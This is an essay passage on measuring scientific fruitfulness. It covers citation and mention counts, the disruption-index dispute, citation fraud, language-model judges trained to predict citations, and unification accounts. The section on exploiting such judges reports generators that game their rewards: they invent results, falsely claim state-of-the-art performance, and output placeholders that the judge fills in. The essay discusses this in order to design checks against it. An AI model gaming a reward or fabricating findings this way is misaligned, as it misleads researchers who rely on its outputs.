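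However, papers that are neglected for a long time rarely become highly cited. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) recalls his earlier finding that the chance of this falls rapidly the longer a paper has gone with almost no citations. Anyone who trains a model on five-year counts will therefore label most neglected papers correctly. But the few wrong labels will include some of the most fruitful papers, and the model will learn to reject similar work.

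### Ideas too basic to cite

Karl Pearson's 1901 paper is a misleading entry in Ke and colleagues' list. It introduced what people now call principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, but its citations did not rise sharply until 2002. By then, statisticians had been using the technique for decades. Harold Hotelling had developed it independently and named it in 1933, and users cited Hotelling, a textbook or nobody instead of Pearson.

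In the extreme case, people stop citing the source at all, as when they use groups without citing Galois. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". An idea's citation count can therefore fall while its use is still growing.

Searching the text of papers for an idea's name finds some of the uses missing from citation counts. This works for "Fourier transform" but not for an idea that has no name or whose name is a common word, such as "field".

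### Counting mentions of open problems

Counting mentions suits open problems, because many have a distinctive name and no single paper that everyone cites. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

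The ranking also made it possible to test the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

One clear advantage of mention counts over ProofAtlas' ranking by language models is that the counts come from what mathematicians wrote in the course of their own work. A ranking based on mentions in papers from before 2026 is also hard to game when someone uses it to evaluate a model, because no AI company can now add mentions to those papers.

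It is less clear how well mentions measure fruitfulness. Some papers prove theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis on November 20, working with internal Claude models. If the proof is correct, all those theorems now hold unconditionally. Other papers mention the hypothesis only to make their subject sound important. A simple count treats both kinds of mention alike, and it favours old problems in large fields over a good conjecture from last year.

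Mention counts would be even easier to raise than citation counts if they were used as a training signal, because an author can mention a problem in one sentence of an introduction without using it for anything.

### The disruption index

Some researchers have tried to extract more from citations than a total. The disruption index, also called the CD index, asks whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. It sorts later papers, usually those from the next five years, into three groups:

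- F papers cite the paper in question but none of its references.
- B papers cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. If 10 later papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite it along with its references, and 6 cite only the references, the index is (10 − 4)/20 = 0.3.

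Now suppose the database is missing the new paper's reference list. No later paper can then count as B or R. All 14 papers that cite the new paper count as F, and the index rises to 14/14 = 1, the maximum.

This quirk underlies a dispute about whether science is slowing down. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average index fell steeply between 1945 and 2010, from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences.

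Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 972,161 papers with a disruption index of exactly 1 were missing from a chart because of a bug in the plotting software, though they were still in the analysis. When they removed these papers from the analysis, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared. In a similar open database, 97% of the papers with an index of 1 had no recorded references. They looked up 100 of those and found that 93 did have references in the original document. They concluded that the average fell mostly because record-keeping improved and fewer papers lost their reference lists.

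Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points when papers with no references were excluded. They also objected to the open database, in which they found 456 *For Dummies* guides and the Captain Underpants children's books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the database used in the original study, and 45 of those had their references recorded there.

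The two sides also disagree about a test with shuffled citations. Holst and colleagues reassigned citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and found that the average index fell by about as much as it did in the real data. Park and colleagues answer that a similar fall should be expected because shuffling effectively preserves R. With R left out of the formula, the average fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data.

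The reply is good evidence that something declined, but weaker evidence that the original study got the size of the decline right. When Park and colleagues reanalysed the original data with their critics' adjustment for missing references, they found a decline in the index of 0.082, less than a quarter of the 0.36 first reported for the physical sciences. Other adjustments in the same calculation account for some of the difference. The drop of 15.5 percentile points sounds larger because most papers have an index close to zero, so a tiny change can move a paper past many others.

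The definition of the index also adds uncertainty. According to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), several versions are equally defensible but may give different results, and nobody knows which citations reflect a real intellectual debt.

Even a perfect disruption index would not measure fruitfulness. A method that makes an old theory usable can lead to much more work, but papers that use the method will often cite the old theory too, which lowers the method's score. Meanwhile, a paper with a single citation can score 1, the maximum. Authors can also easily game the index by citing fewer papers, and a model trained to maximise it would learn to leave out references.

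### How people buy and fake citations

Raising an ordinary citation count takes slightly more effort. In 2010 Cyril Labbé invented a researcher called Ike Antkare and put about 100 computer-generated nonsense papers online, all citing one another. Google Scholar, which collects papers from across the web, gave Antkare an h-index of 94, meaning that 94 of the papers had at least 94 citations each. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) describes a similar trick in which six fake documents by a non-existent author added 774 citations to 129 genuine papers.

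In 2024 Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues created a Google Scholar profile for another fictional scientist. They used ChatGPT to write 20 papers that each cited the other 19, which produced 380 citations. They then bought 50 more from a vendor for $300, or $6 each.

Members of a citation ring can raise their citation counts by citing one another, without fake people or money. Suppose ten researchers each write five papers a year, and every paper cites three papers by each of the other nine. Each member then gains 9 × 5 × 3 = 135 citations a year, none of them self-citations.

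Journals manipulate citations too. *Nefarious Numbers* (Arnold and Fowler, 2010) describes an editor who wrote a review article every January about the journal's previous two years, the period that counts towards its impact factor. The 2004 review had 277 references, 195 of them to the editor's own journal. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (Schubotz and Solovej, 2025) reports that other editors accept papers and then press the authors to add citations.

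The subtlest way to inflate citation counts is to add references that readers of the paper cannot see. When a publisher registers a paper, it sends the paper's reference list to the databases that count citations. *Sneaked references* (2023) found at least three journals in which these lists had extra entries that did not appear in the papers.

### Why mathematics is an easy target

Mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so a few extra citations make a large difference. Arnold and Fowler give the example of an algebra journal whose publisher congratulated the editors on a 1.7% rise in impact factor that came from one additional citation.

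Dividing a paper's citation count by its field's average makes scores cheaper to inflate in fields where papers are cited less. At $6 each, ten citations cost $60. If the average mathematics paper has 4 citations and the average biomedical paper has 20, those ten citations raise a mathematics paper's score by 2.5 but a biomedical paper's by only 0.5.

Clarivate, the company that owns the Web of Science, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers that counts in some university rankings. In 2019 the university with the most mathematicians on the list was China Medical University in Taiwan, which had no mathematics department. In 2023 Clarivate left mathematics out, saying that the field's low citation rates made it more vulnerable to manipulation. Clarivate's David Pendlebury said in Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers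 list* that one topic had come to dominate the subject, and that this "had all the markings of people gaming". Mathematics returned to the list in November 2025.

The International Mathematical Union and its counterpart for industrial and applied mathematics set up a working group on fraudulent publishing. Its first report, *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025), covers bad practice of very different degrees. The London Mathematical Society's *IMU issues report on fraudulent publishing in mathematics* gives excessive self-citation as an example of occasional poor practice and false claims of co-authorship as an example of systematic bad practice. The group's second publication, *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025), recommends countermeasures. The governing bodies of the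 two organisations that set up the group endorsed it.

According to the review *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026), the contributors to a recent book on the misuse of citation metrics argue that heavy reliance on metrics gives even otherwise honest researchers an incentive to game them. If the contributors are right, removing a few dishonest people would not be enough to stop the gaming.

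### Which defence stops which attack

Most defences work against one kind of manipulation and leave the others alone.

| Defence | Attack it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring self-citations | Authors who cite themselves | Rings and paid citations |
| Searching for groups that cite one another unusually often | Rings | Paid citations scattered across unrelated papers |
| Counting only citations from vetted journals | Fake profiles, uploaded nonsense and predatory journals | Pressure from editors of vetted journals |
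| Comparing registered references with the paper itself | Sneaked references | Any reference that the paper prints |
| Excluding authors with implausibly many papers | Bulk buyers of ready-made papers | Buyers who stay below the threshold |
| Having experts read the work | Most of the above | Far too much work for the experts to read |

Clarivate looks for excessive self-citation, citation rings and implausible output, and also excludes people with a record of misconduct. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* reports that Clarivate removed about 2,400 researchers from its 2025 list of highly cited researchers, up from 2,000 the year before. These figures don't include any cases Clarivate missed.

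Citation rings are especially hard to identify in mathematics. A dozen people who work on an obscure topic will honestly cite one another in most of their papers, because nobody else has written about it. A strict filter would remove them along with the cheats, and some fruitful ideas start in such groups.

Vetting journals avoids that problem by checking where a citation comes from. The database zbMATH Open, which the European Mathematical Society helps to edit, selects which journals to index. Schubotz and Solovej explain that it can drop a journal whose standards slip, or index only the relevant papers in a journal that covers many fields. Ike Antkare would have had no citations there. But mathematicians now post many important results online long before a journal publishes them, so vetted counts arrive later.

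A simpler protection for an evaluation signal is to use only citations made before anyone had a reason to manipulate them for the test. This doesn't help with training, because a model that writes new papers will eventually need scores based on new citations. Systems that learn to predict citations, covered in the next section, also learn from any fraud in their data.

### Papers written by AI

Language models have made it much easier to inflate citation counts with fake papers. A fluent fake on a plausible topic may fool a reader, which Labbé's nonsense papers would not have done. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) examined AI-generated papers on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, and found that they cited one researcher disproportionately often. Its trial uploads also exposed weaknesses in how the site checks what people post.

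Honest AI-written papers could also distort citation counts through their volume. If OpenAI's 722 mathematical papers had 25 references each, they would contain about 18,000 citations, in a field where a single citation can change a journal's impact factor by 1.7%. Any pattern in how the model selects references would then appear in the citation record as if hundreds of mathematicians shared it.

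In 2025 Andres Algaba, who had also worked on the disruption dispute, and several colleagues found evidence of one such habit. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to suggest references for 10,000 papers. Its suggestions, about 275,000 in total, favoured papers that already had many citations even more strongly than human authors do. In the model of Wang and colleagues, this is stronger preferential attachment, so a paper's citation count would depend more on an early lead and less on its fitness. None of the defences in the table would catch this, because it involves no cheating.

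## Models trained to predict citations

Waiting five years for citations is impractical when a generator produces thousands of ideas a day. A model that predicts citations from a paper's text can give a score within seconds. According to *MIRAI* (2026), researchers have worked on such predictions for well over a decade, first using hand-picked features of a paper's content, authors and venue, and more recently using language models applied to the title and abstract.

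Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, went further and used citation predictions to train a model that proposes research. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over all future years. Under that definition, anyone who predicts citations perfectly has perfect judgment, so the paper's accuracy figures alone can't show that a model has research taste.

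### From papers to pairs

Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024 on arXiv, the site where most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers. To correct for age and field, they paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as better.

A pair qualified only if the two papers differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 30 and 20 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 80 does not. This produced 720,341 pairs, of which 83% came from physics and under 5% from mathematics.

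The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The two papers' citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. Such wide gaps make the labels more reliable but also make the test easier, as the confidence filter did in TASTE.

### The group-relative update

The judge is a language model that reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, writes out its reasoning, and answers A or B. Tong and colleagues trained it with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model judges each pair eight times, and each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each reward with the average for the group, so a correct answer has more influence when the other seven are wrong, and the model learns nothing from a pair it always gets right.

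The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. Nobody knows how many citations a proposal would get, so the trained judge supplies the reward. It compares every two ideas in a group, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas there are six comparisons, which might come out like this:

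| Idea | Comparisons won | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The last column is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − 0.5) / 0.373

The algorithm makes the text of A and B more probable and the text of C and D less probable, pushing three times as hard on A as on B. A cap limits how much one update can change any probability, and a penalty reduces how far the model drifts from its starting point. That penalty was thirty times weaker for the generator than for the judge. The real groups had eight ideas each, so each group took 28 comparisons.

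The average reward in such a tournament is always 0.5, so four worthless ideas earn the same average reward as four brilliant ones. If the ideas are equally good, some other difference between them decides the winner, and the algorithm will reinforce that difference.

### How well the judge predicts

These are the results for the most accurate judge, which started from Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters:

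| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

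These percentages are stricter than ordinary pairwise accuracy because the judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times. Tossing a coin would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards. Much of that improvement probably came from no longer favouring one position, and some of the larger model's improvement may have too.

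GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained judge beat it by 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 was better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse on mathematics (84.8% against 89.7%). A majority vote of three other untrained models reached 84.4%, although each was shown every pair in only one order, which is easier. Training brought a fairly small open model up to the level of the large commercial ones. This isn't evidence that its judgment is better than theirs, but it is useful in a reward model, which has to make many comparisons.

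The wide citation gaps also make every model in the table look more accurate. In *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for scientific forecasting, the best system's predictions of citations after 12 months had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the real counts. If predictions and counts both followed a bell curve, a system with that correlation would order about 68% of random pairs correctly. The gap requirement matters most in mathematics, where a lead of 32 citations is unusual. For mathematics papers from 2025, Tong and colleagues lowered the requirement to 12 citations and still found only 104 pairs.

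### Later papers, other fields and matched authors

The results for late 2025 are the most impressive. On older papers, a language model can partly rely on training data about their reception. In the main test, for example, one of the judge's outputs stated that a technique in particle physics "has become a standard tool", and another that a software library had over 10,000 citations. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found that language models recall highly cited papers better, though the correlation across 17 models was only 0.15. The papers from September to December 2025 appeared after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues started from, and their judge still scored 81.4%, so it must have learned something that predicts citations.

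However, Tong and colleagues counted those citations in July 2026, when the papers were between seven and eleven months old. Wang and colleagues found that early counts are least reliable for the papers that end up with the most citations. The result shows that a model can predict early uptake, but not that it can predict the infinite sum in the definition.

To test whether the judgment transfers between fields, Tong and colleagues trained a separate judge on computer science alone. It improved on the untrained model by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 for the judge trained on all fields. Some of what the judge learns therefore transfers, but most of the gain in these two fields required training on papers from outside computer science. On the biology preprints, the 5.6-point gain of the judge trained on all fields amounts to nine pairs.

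They also checked whether prestige or topic could explain the gain. The judge never sees authors' names, but it might guess from an abstract that a famous laboratory wrote it. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter. In another 245 pairs, the papers were on closely related topics, as measured by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 points, depending on the test and the size of the model, so prestige and broad topic can't explain the whole gain. The controls are imperfect, since a professor's papers have different co-authors, and one of two similar topics may be more fashionable.

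### Taste or popularity

The 86.3% on online attention could be further evidence of general judgment, or the judge could have learned only to recognise what gets talked about. The attention scores come from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of papers in news stories, social media, patents and policy documents. One could separate the two explanations by testing the judge on pairs in which the more cited paper got less attention. A judge that had learned about scientific value should still pick the more cited paper, while one that had learned about publicity should often pick the other.

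The test behind the 88.5% on review scores mostly covers the easy part of reviewers' job, which is identifying poor papers. The NeurIPS comparison with citations showed that they do this fairly well. The test used only the top and bottom tenth of submissions each year, and the typical gap between the two papers being compared was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In the example that Tong and colleagues print, one paper had an average rating of 10 and the other 0. The result is therefore less reassuring than it might seem from the fact that reviewers read a paper before anyone cites it.

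The judge's written reasoning often refers to popularity. When the judge compared Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 with a paper on extracting information from text, it chose the Gemini report for its "brand power, scope, and immediate impact". This choice was correct but required no opinion about the science. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) looked inside a language model for features that predict how often people cite a paper. The useful features indicated that the paper was a survey, concerned particular new technologies, or used specialised jargon. The first two mostly affect how easily other researchers find a paper.

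In Tong and colleagues' example from pure mathematics, one paper proved a version of the Yoneda lemma, a basic result of category theory, in a newer setting, and the other studied certain categories used in algebra and geometry. A smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, chose the first paper, and its stated reason was that the Yoneda lemma is fundamental. The larger judge correctly chose the second, on the grounds that its results would be useful in more areas. The larger judge's explanation at least resembles reasoning about fruitfulness, but a single example can't show that the judge usually reasons this way or that its stated reasons determine its answers.

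A more basic problem with calling this taste is that most abstracts report how the research turned out, which a researcher choosing a project can't yet know. The judge preferred one paper partly because its abstract claimed that a model matched OpenAI's o1, and another because its method had contributed to a successful family of models.

### What the generator's win rate measures

Tong and colleagues trained two generators, using the 4-billion-parameter judge for the reward. They then had the trained and untrained versions of each generator propose a follow-up to each of 200 papers, and asked GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which proposal would get more citations. By majority vote, the larger trained generator beat its untrained version on 81.5% of the papers, and on 83.0% of 200 papers from later in 2025.

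They then repeated the training with a reward from the same 4-billion-parameter model before it was trained on citation data. That generator won 73.0% on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. A generator that had learned nothing would win about 50%, so between 60% and 75% of the improvement required no citation data. Without citation training, the judge could reward only what a language model already associates with impact. The three evaluators probably have similar associations, since they are also language models and received the same instructions as the judge did during training.

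Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it scored 84.4% on pairs of real papers. But it may be less accurate on text that a generator has optimised against a similar judge. Mishra and colleagues found a failure of this kind with competition problems.

The larger generator's average win rate against proposals from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3% to 54.2%, though the generator still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than not. Those three models also made up the judging panel, so each sometimes judged its own proposals. No human expert rated the proposals, and nobody carried any of them out, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

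### Predicting impact for a given goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise this design because a judge that compares papers with different aims can rely on the popularity of the topic or the wording of the results. They used a language model to extract two paragraphs from each of 100,000 computer science papers, one stating the research goal and one describing the idea. They instructed it to leave out results, comparisons with other methods and claims of superiority.

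They then sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year. The lowest level ends at about a third of a citation per year, and the highest begins at 40. They used half of the papers to train and test a reward model, which predicts the level from the goal and the idea. They kept the other half for the generator, so that it would not train on papers the reward model had memorised.

The reward model predicted the exact level for 48.0% of test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without training. It was within one level for 90.6%, compared with 75.3%. Guessing would get the exact level about 20% of the time. This is good evidence that text without results contains information about citations. However, the test papers came from the same years as the training papers, 2010 to 2024, so the test does not show that the model can predict citations for later papers. The model may also have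 read about many of these papers before this training began.

A simpler baseline, a standard statistical classifier given only the words in the research goal, got 34.5% exactly right, better than GPT-5, which was given both the goal and the idea. Adding the words of the idea raised the classifier's score to only 36.2%. This suggests that one can largely predict citations from the problem a paper addresses. Choosing a good problem is part of taste, but so is recognising a fashionable one, and these scores may partly reflect fashion because Kale and colleagues adjusted citations for a paper's age but not for its subfield.

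During training, all the ideas in a group share one goal, so the goal can't affect which of them scores highest. The generator therefore can't raise its reward by switching to a more popular problem, which is an advantage over the earlier design. But each goal in the data came with only the idea from its own paper, so the reward model was never trained on a successful and an unsuccessful idea for the same goal. Ranking ideas that share a goal is its only task during reinforcement learning, and the 48.0% doesn't show how well it would do that.

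### How Kale and colleagues scored their generator

Three OpenAI models judged, by majority vote, whether each generated idea was at least comparable in expected scientific contribution to the idea from the real paper that had the same goal. The success rate was 30.66% for the original generator, 26.61% after it had learned to imitate real papers, and 51.66% after reinforcement learning.

The three evaluators disagreed a great deal about the absolute numbers:

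| Evaluator | Original generator | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| Majority | 30.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4.1 approved most ideas and GPT-5.1 rejected most, so GPT-4o often cast the deciding vote. All three rated the final generator above the earlier versions, but GPT-5.1, the newest of them, rated four out of five of the final generator's ideas weaker than the real ones.

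The evaluators also knew how well cited the real paper was. Their instructions told them to hold an idea to a high standard if the paper belonged to a high level. We can work out which papers the generator beat from another score that Kale and colleagues report. It gives each success between 1 and 5 points, according to the citation level of the real paper, and each failure zero. The final generator averaged 0.763 points per idea. Dividing by its success rate gives

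0.763 / 0.5166 ≈ 1.48

points per success, while the average for all the real papers was 2.93. The generator therefore succeeded mostly against papers from the two lowest levels, which get fewer than five citations a year, in front of evaluators who knew this. The 51.66% doesn't mean that its ideas are as promising as typical published research.

### One topic and no results

*TastyBench* is a much smaller test that removes most of the shortcuts at once. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 by citation velocity, the rate at which they gained citations in their first 15 months. All 38 propose ways to improve language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, and each has at least 20 citations. A language model reduced every abstract to its core idea, without results. Other models then chose the more promising idea from each pair, and their choices determined a ranking.

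Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at this. They did no better when asked explicitly about citation velocity instead of which project to pursue. For 25 of the papers, replacing the core idea with a 300-to-400-word summary of the method didn't help much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the real one only when it read the full introductions and methods sections, which often hint at the results.

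The results do not show that language models lack taste. With 38 papers, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.3 in either direction, so the test could miss a modest ability. The test also excluded papers with few citations and work that went unpublished because the idea failed. Human experts might do just as badly, since reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted NeurIPS papers either, but *TastyBench* has no human results for comparison.

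Still, the three studies together suggest that judges predict citations well when they can see the results and the pairs have wide citation gaps. They also do well without results when the topics vary. The models in *TastyBench* had neither advantage and failed, but they also hadn't been trained for the task, so the comparison isn't clean. Tong and colleagues' judge did improve on pairs with similar topics, but it could read the results in the abstracts. The obvious next experiment is to train a judge on abstracts without results and test it on pairs of recent papers that share a topic.

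### How a generator could exploit such a judge

The easiest way to exploit the judge is to invent results. Tong and colleagues asked their generators for abstracts like those of typical papers, so the generators described experiments that nobody had run. One abstract from the trained generator proposes a new way to explore solutions during reinforcement learning, then reports that the method recovers correct answers that were previously out of reach. The untrained generator did much the same. But a judge trained on real abstracts can be expected to reward such claims, because in real papers experiments usually support them.

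Removing results from the training data does not fully solve this. Kale and colleagues' prompt prohibited the phrase "state-of-the-art" and any discussion of expected outcomes. One sample from their final generator nevertheless included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, with far fewer labelled examples than earlier methods. Their reward model had learned from descriptions without such claims, so its training had not taught it to recognise false ones.

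A generator can also leave the original paper's topic. Tong and colleagues' prompt allowed this, and a model under strong pressure might turn every starting point into a proposal about language models. A generator can instead promise something that people cite for convenience. The judge correctly expected more citations for the software library Open3D than for a new algorithm, but a proposal can promise a popular library in one sentence.

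Style is even easier to game. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes a study of 4.3 million papers in which longer abstracts were associated with more citations in almost every journal. A citation-trained judge could learn this pattern, and a generator could then raise its score by writing longer abstracts. Acknowledging earlier work may even lower the score. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a judge that treated a citation as a sign that an idea was unoriginal. If a judge sees only the final text, a generator can look more original by leaving out its sources.

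These exploits are partly speculative, because Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues did not look for them systematically. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, observed several while training an idea generator against a different kind of judge. This judge was a language model that compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and rewarded matches. The generator learned to write ideas that were very long, vague, or specific but irrelevant. It also learned to output a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which had been given the real abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and then rewarded the match.

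Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge, testing them on 177 ideas from their training runs that seven experts had labelled. When a single model made the decision in one step, 15% of the ideas it rewarded were undeserving. The final version, in which two models debate and a third decides, rewarded none of the undeserving ideas. But they had used the same 177 ideas to choose between versions, and a generator trained against the final judge may find exploits that don't appear in those ideas.

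### Checks on a citation-trained judge

A direct check is to change one thing about an idea and see whether its score changes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) provide test material for this in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They had a language model write 15 variants of each of 600 ideas from machine learning papers. Some variants changed only the style, for instance by adding grand claims or emphasising novelty. Others removed the substance, introduced a logical flaw, or added useful detail.

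Ordinary LLM judges scored the version with more substance higher in only 50.4% of comparisons. This isn't quite the same as guessing, because ties counted as failures. When Ji and colleagues added a module that warns the judge about stylistic features, the figure rose to 75.9%. Anyone could run a citation-trained judge on the same variants and add one that pairs a weak idea with an impressive invented result. If that variant scores higher than the plain version of a good idea, the judge is unsafe to use as a reward.

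Another approach is to remove the cues before scoring. *TIGER* (2026) describes a generator whose reward model predicts a particular researcher's preferences instead of citations. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, so persuasive wording alone should not help. The rewriting preserves the idea's scientific content, so an invented result could survive it. A separate judge deducts points for other weaknesses, such as largely repeating existing work.

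*SciImpact* (2026) reports a similar test for predictions about software, datasets and models. It deleted star counts, download numbers and words such as "trending" from the descriptions, and accuracy hardly changed. The equivalent test for abstracts would delete the results and the names of famous models. A large fall in accuracy would show that the judge had depended heavily on them.

During training, researchers can also score the generator's ideas with a second judge that was trained on different papers and is never used for the reward. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's level off or fall, the generator is exploiting something peculiar to the first. This check would miss a weakness that both judges share, such as a bias toward fashionable topics. To catch that, researchers have to look at the ideas as a group. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*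 (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) classifies ideas by the kind of opportunity they pursue and by their style of research. Researchers could apply such a classification during training and treat a concentration of ideas in fewer categories as a warning sign, even if every score improved.

Other researchers already use Tong and colleagues' judge to evaluate generated proposals. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports how often the judge predicts that a generated proposal will lead to more citations than a reconstructed version of a proposal funded by the US National Science Foundation. The judge was trained on abstracts of finished papers, so its accuracy on proposals is unknown. Its weights are public, so anyone can train a generator to score well on it, and a high score would then no longer be independent evidence that the generator's ideas are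 good.

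## Unification and compression

An idea unifies if it accounts for many facts with few independent assumptions or patterns of argument. Unification depends only on the idea and the facts it covers, so someone could in principle measure it on the day of publication, whereas a judge trained on citations has to guess how other people will react to the idea. Measuring unification requires counting the assumptions, and a writer can often change the count by rephrasing them.

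### Counting independent laws

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) argued that science makes the world more comprehensible by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as basic. His main example was the kinetic theory of gases. Physicists once had to accept three separate facts: how a gas's pressure, volume and temperature are related, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat they absorb. All three follow from the kinetic theory's assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies follow from the same laws of mechanics.

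Joining Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with the word "and" also turns two statements into one. One statement can likewise be split into two, since the laws of mechanics are logically equivalent to Galileo's law together with "if Galileo's law holds, so do the laws of mechanics". Friedman therefore counted only statements that people could accept independently, meaning that some evidence would be enough for one but not for the other. Rolling balls down slopes supports Galileo's law without supporting Kepler's, so the conjunction still counts as two laws. But the only reason to believe the "if" statement may be that one already believes the laws of mechanics. In that case, the split is illegitimate and mechanics counts as one law.

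Friedman admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to say about independent acceptability. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, interpret it in terms of probability, so that evidence is enough to accept a statement if it raises the statement's probability above some threshold. The count then depends on how people happened to get their evidence. If someone's only evidence for two unrelated laws was one very reliable textbook, that evidence would be enough to accept each law and their conjunction, so the two laws would count as one.

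Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that many good explanations combine laws that are each supported by separate evidence. For example, physicists use the gas law and the conservation of energy to derive how a gas cools when it expands without gaining heat. Under Friedman's rule, this combination is a mere conjunction, so it cannot explain anything. Roche and Sober think a modified rule can avoid this objection, but they raise another problem with counting independent statements. Suppose that deriving the gas law from mechanics requires an extra assumption linking temperature to molecular motion, and that deriving Galileo's law requires a different one. Replacing the two laws with mechanics then leaves three independent statements instead of two, because the two assumptions count as well.

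They also doubt that a good explanation has to unify. A rose and a fire hydrant are both red, but the right explanation gives each its own cause. A signal that always rewarded unification would favour a false common cause even when the similarity is a coincidence.

### Patterns of argument

In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, Kitcher credits Friedman's essay with redirecting his thinking. He proposed in 1981 to count patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus instructions for filling them. In Newton's pattern, one fills in a body's mass and the force on it, applies the rule that force equals mass times acceleration, and derives the body's path. Physicists have used it for planets, pendulums and cannonballs. The best set of patterns yields many conclusions from few patterns and tightly restricts what can fill the blanks. The lecture notes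 *Explanation II* call these virtues scope, simplicity and stringency. Kitcher didn't say how to weigh them against each other, so two people could apply his account to the same theories and rank them differently.

The conjunction of Galileo's and Kepler's laws seems to do well on the first two virtues, because the single pattern "A and B, therefore A" yields both laws, along with every other accepted statement. Kitcher ruled out such cases by counting a unification as spurious if someone could derive any sentence at all after relaxing the instructions for the blanks, while still filling them with expressions of the same grammatical kind. The conjunction fails this test because anyone can replace A with "the Moon is made of cheese." Newton's pattern yields only statements about motion. It could still yield any motion if physicists invented a new force for every body, so its power to unify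 comes from reusing the same few force laws.

### When one fact predicts another

In 2003 Wayne Myrvold proposed a measure that uses probabilities and so avoids counting laws altogether. A hypothesis h unifies two facts, a and b, if assuming h makes each more informative about the other:

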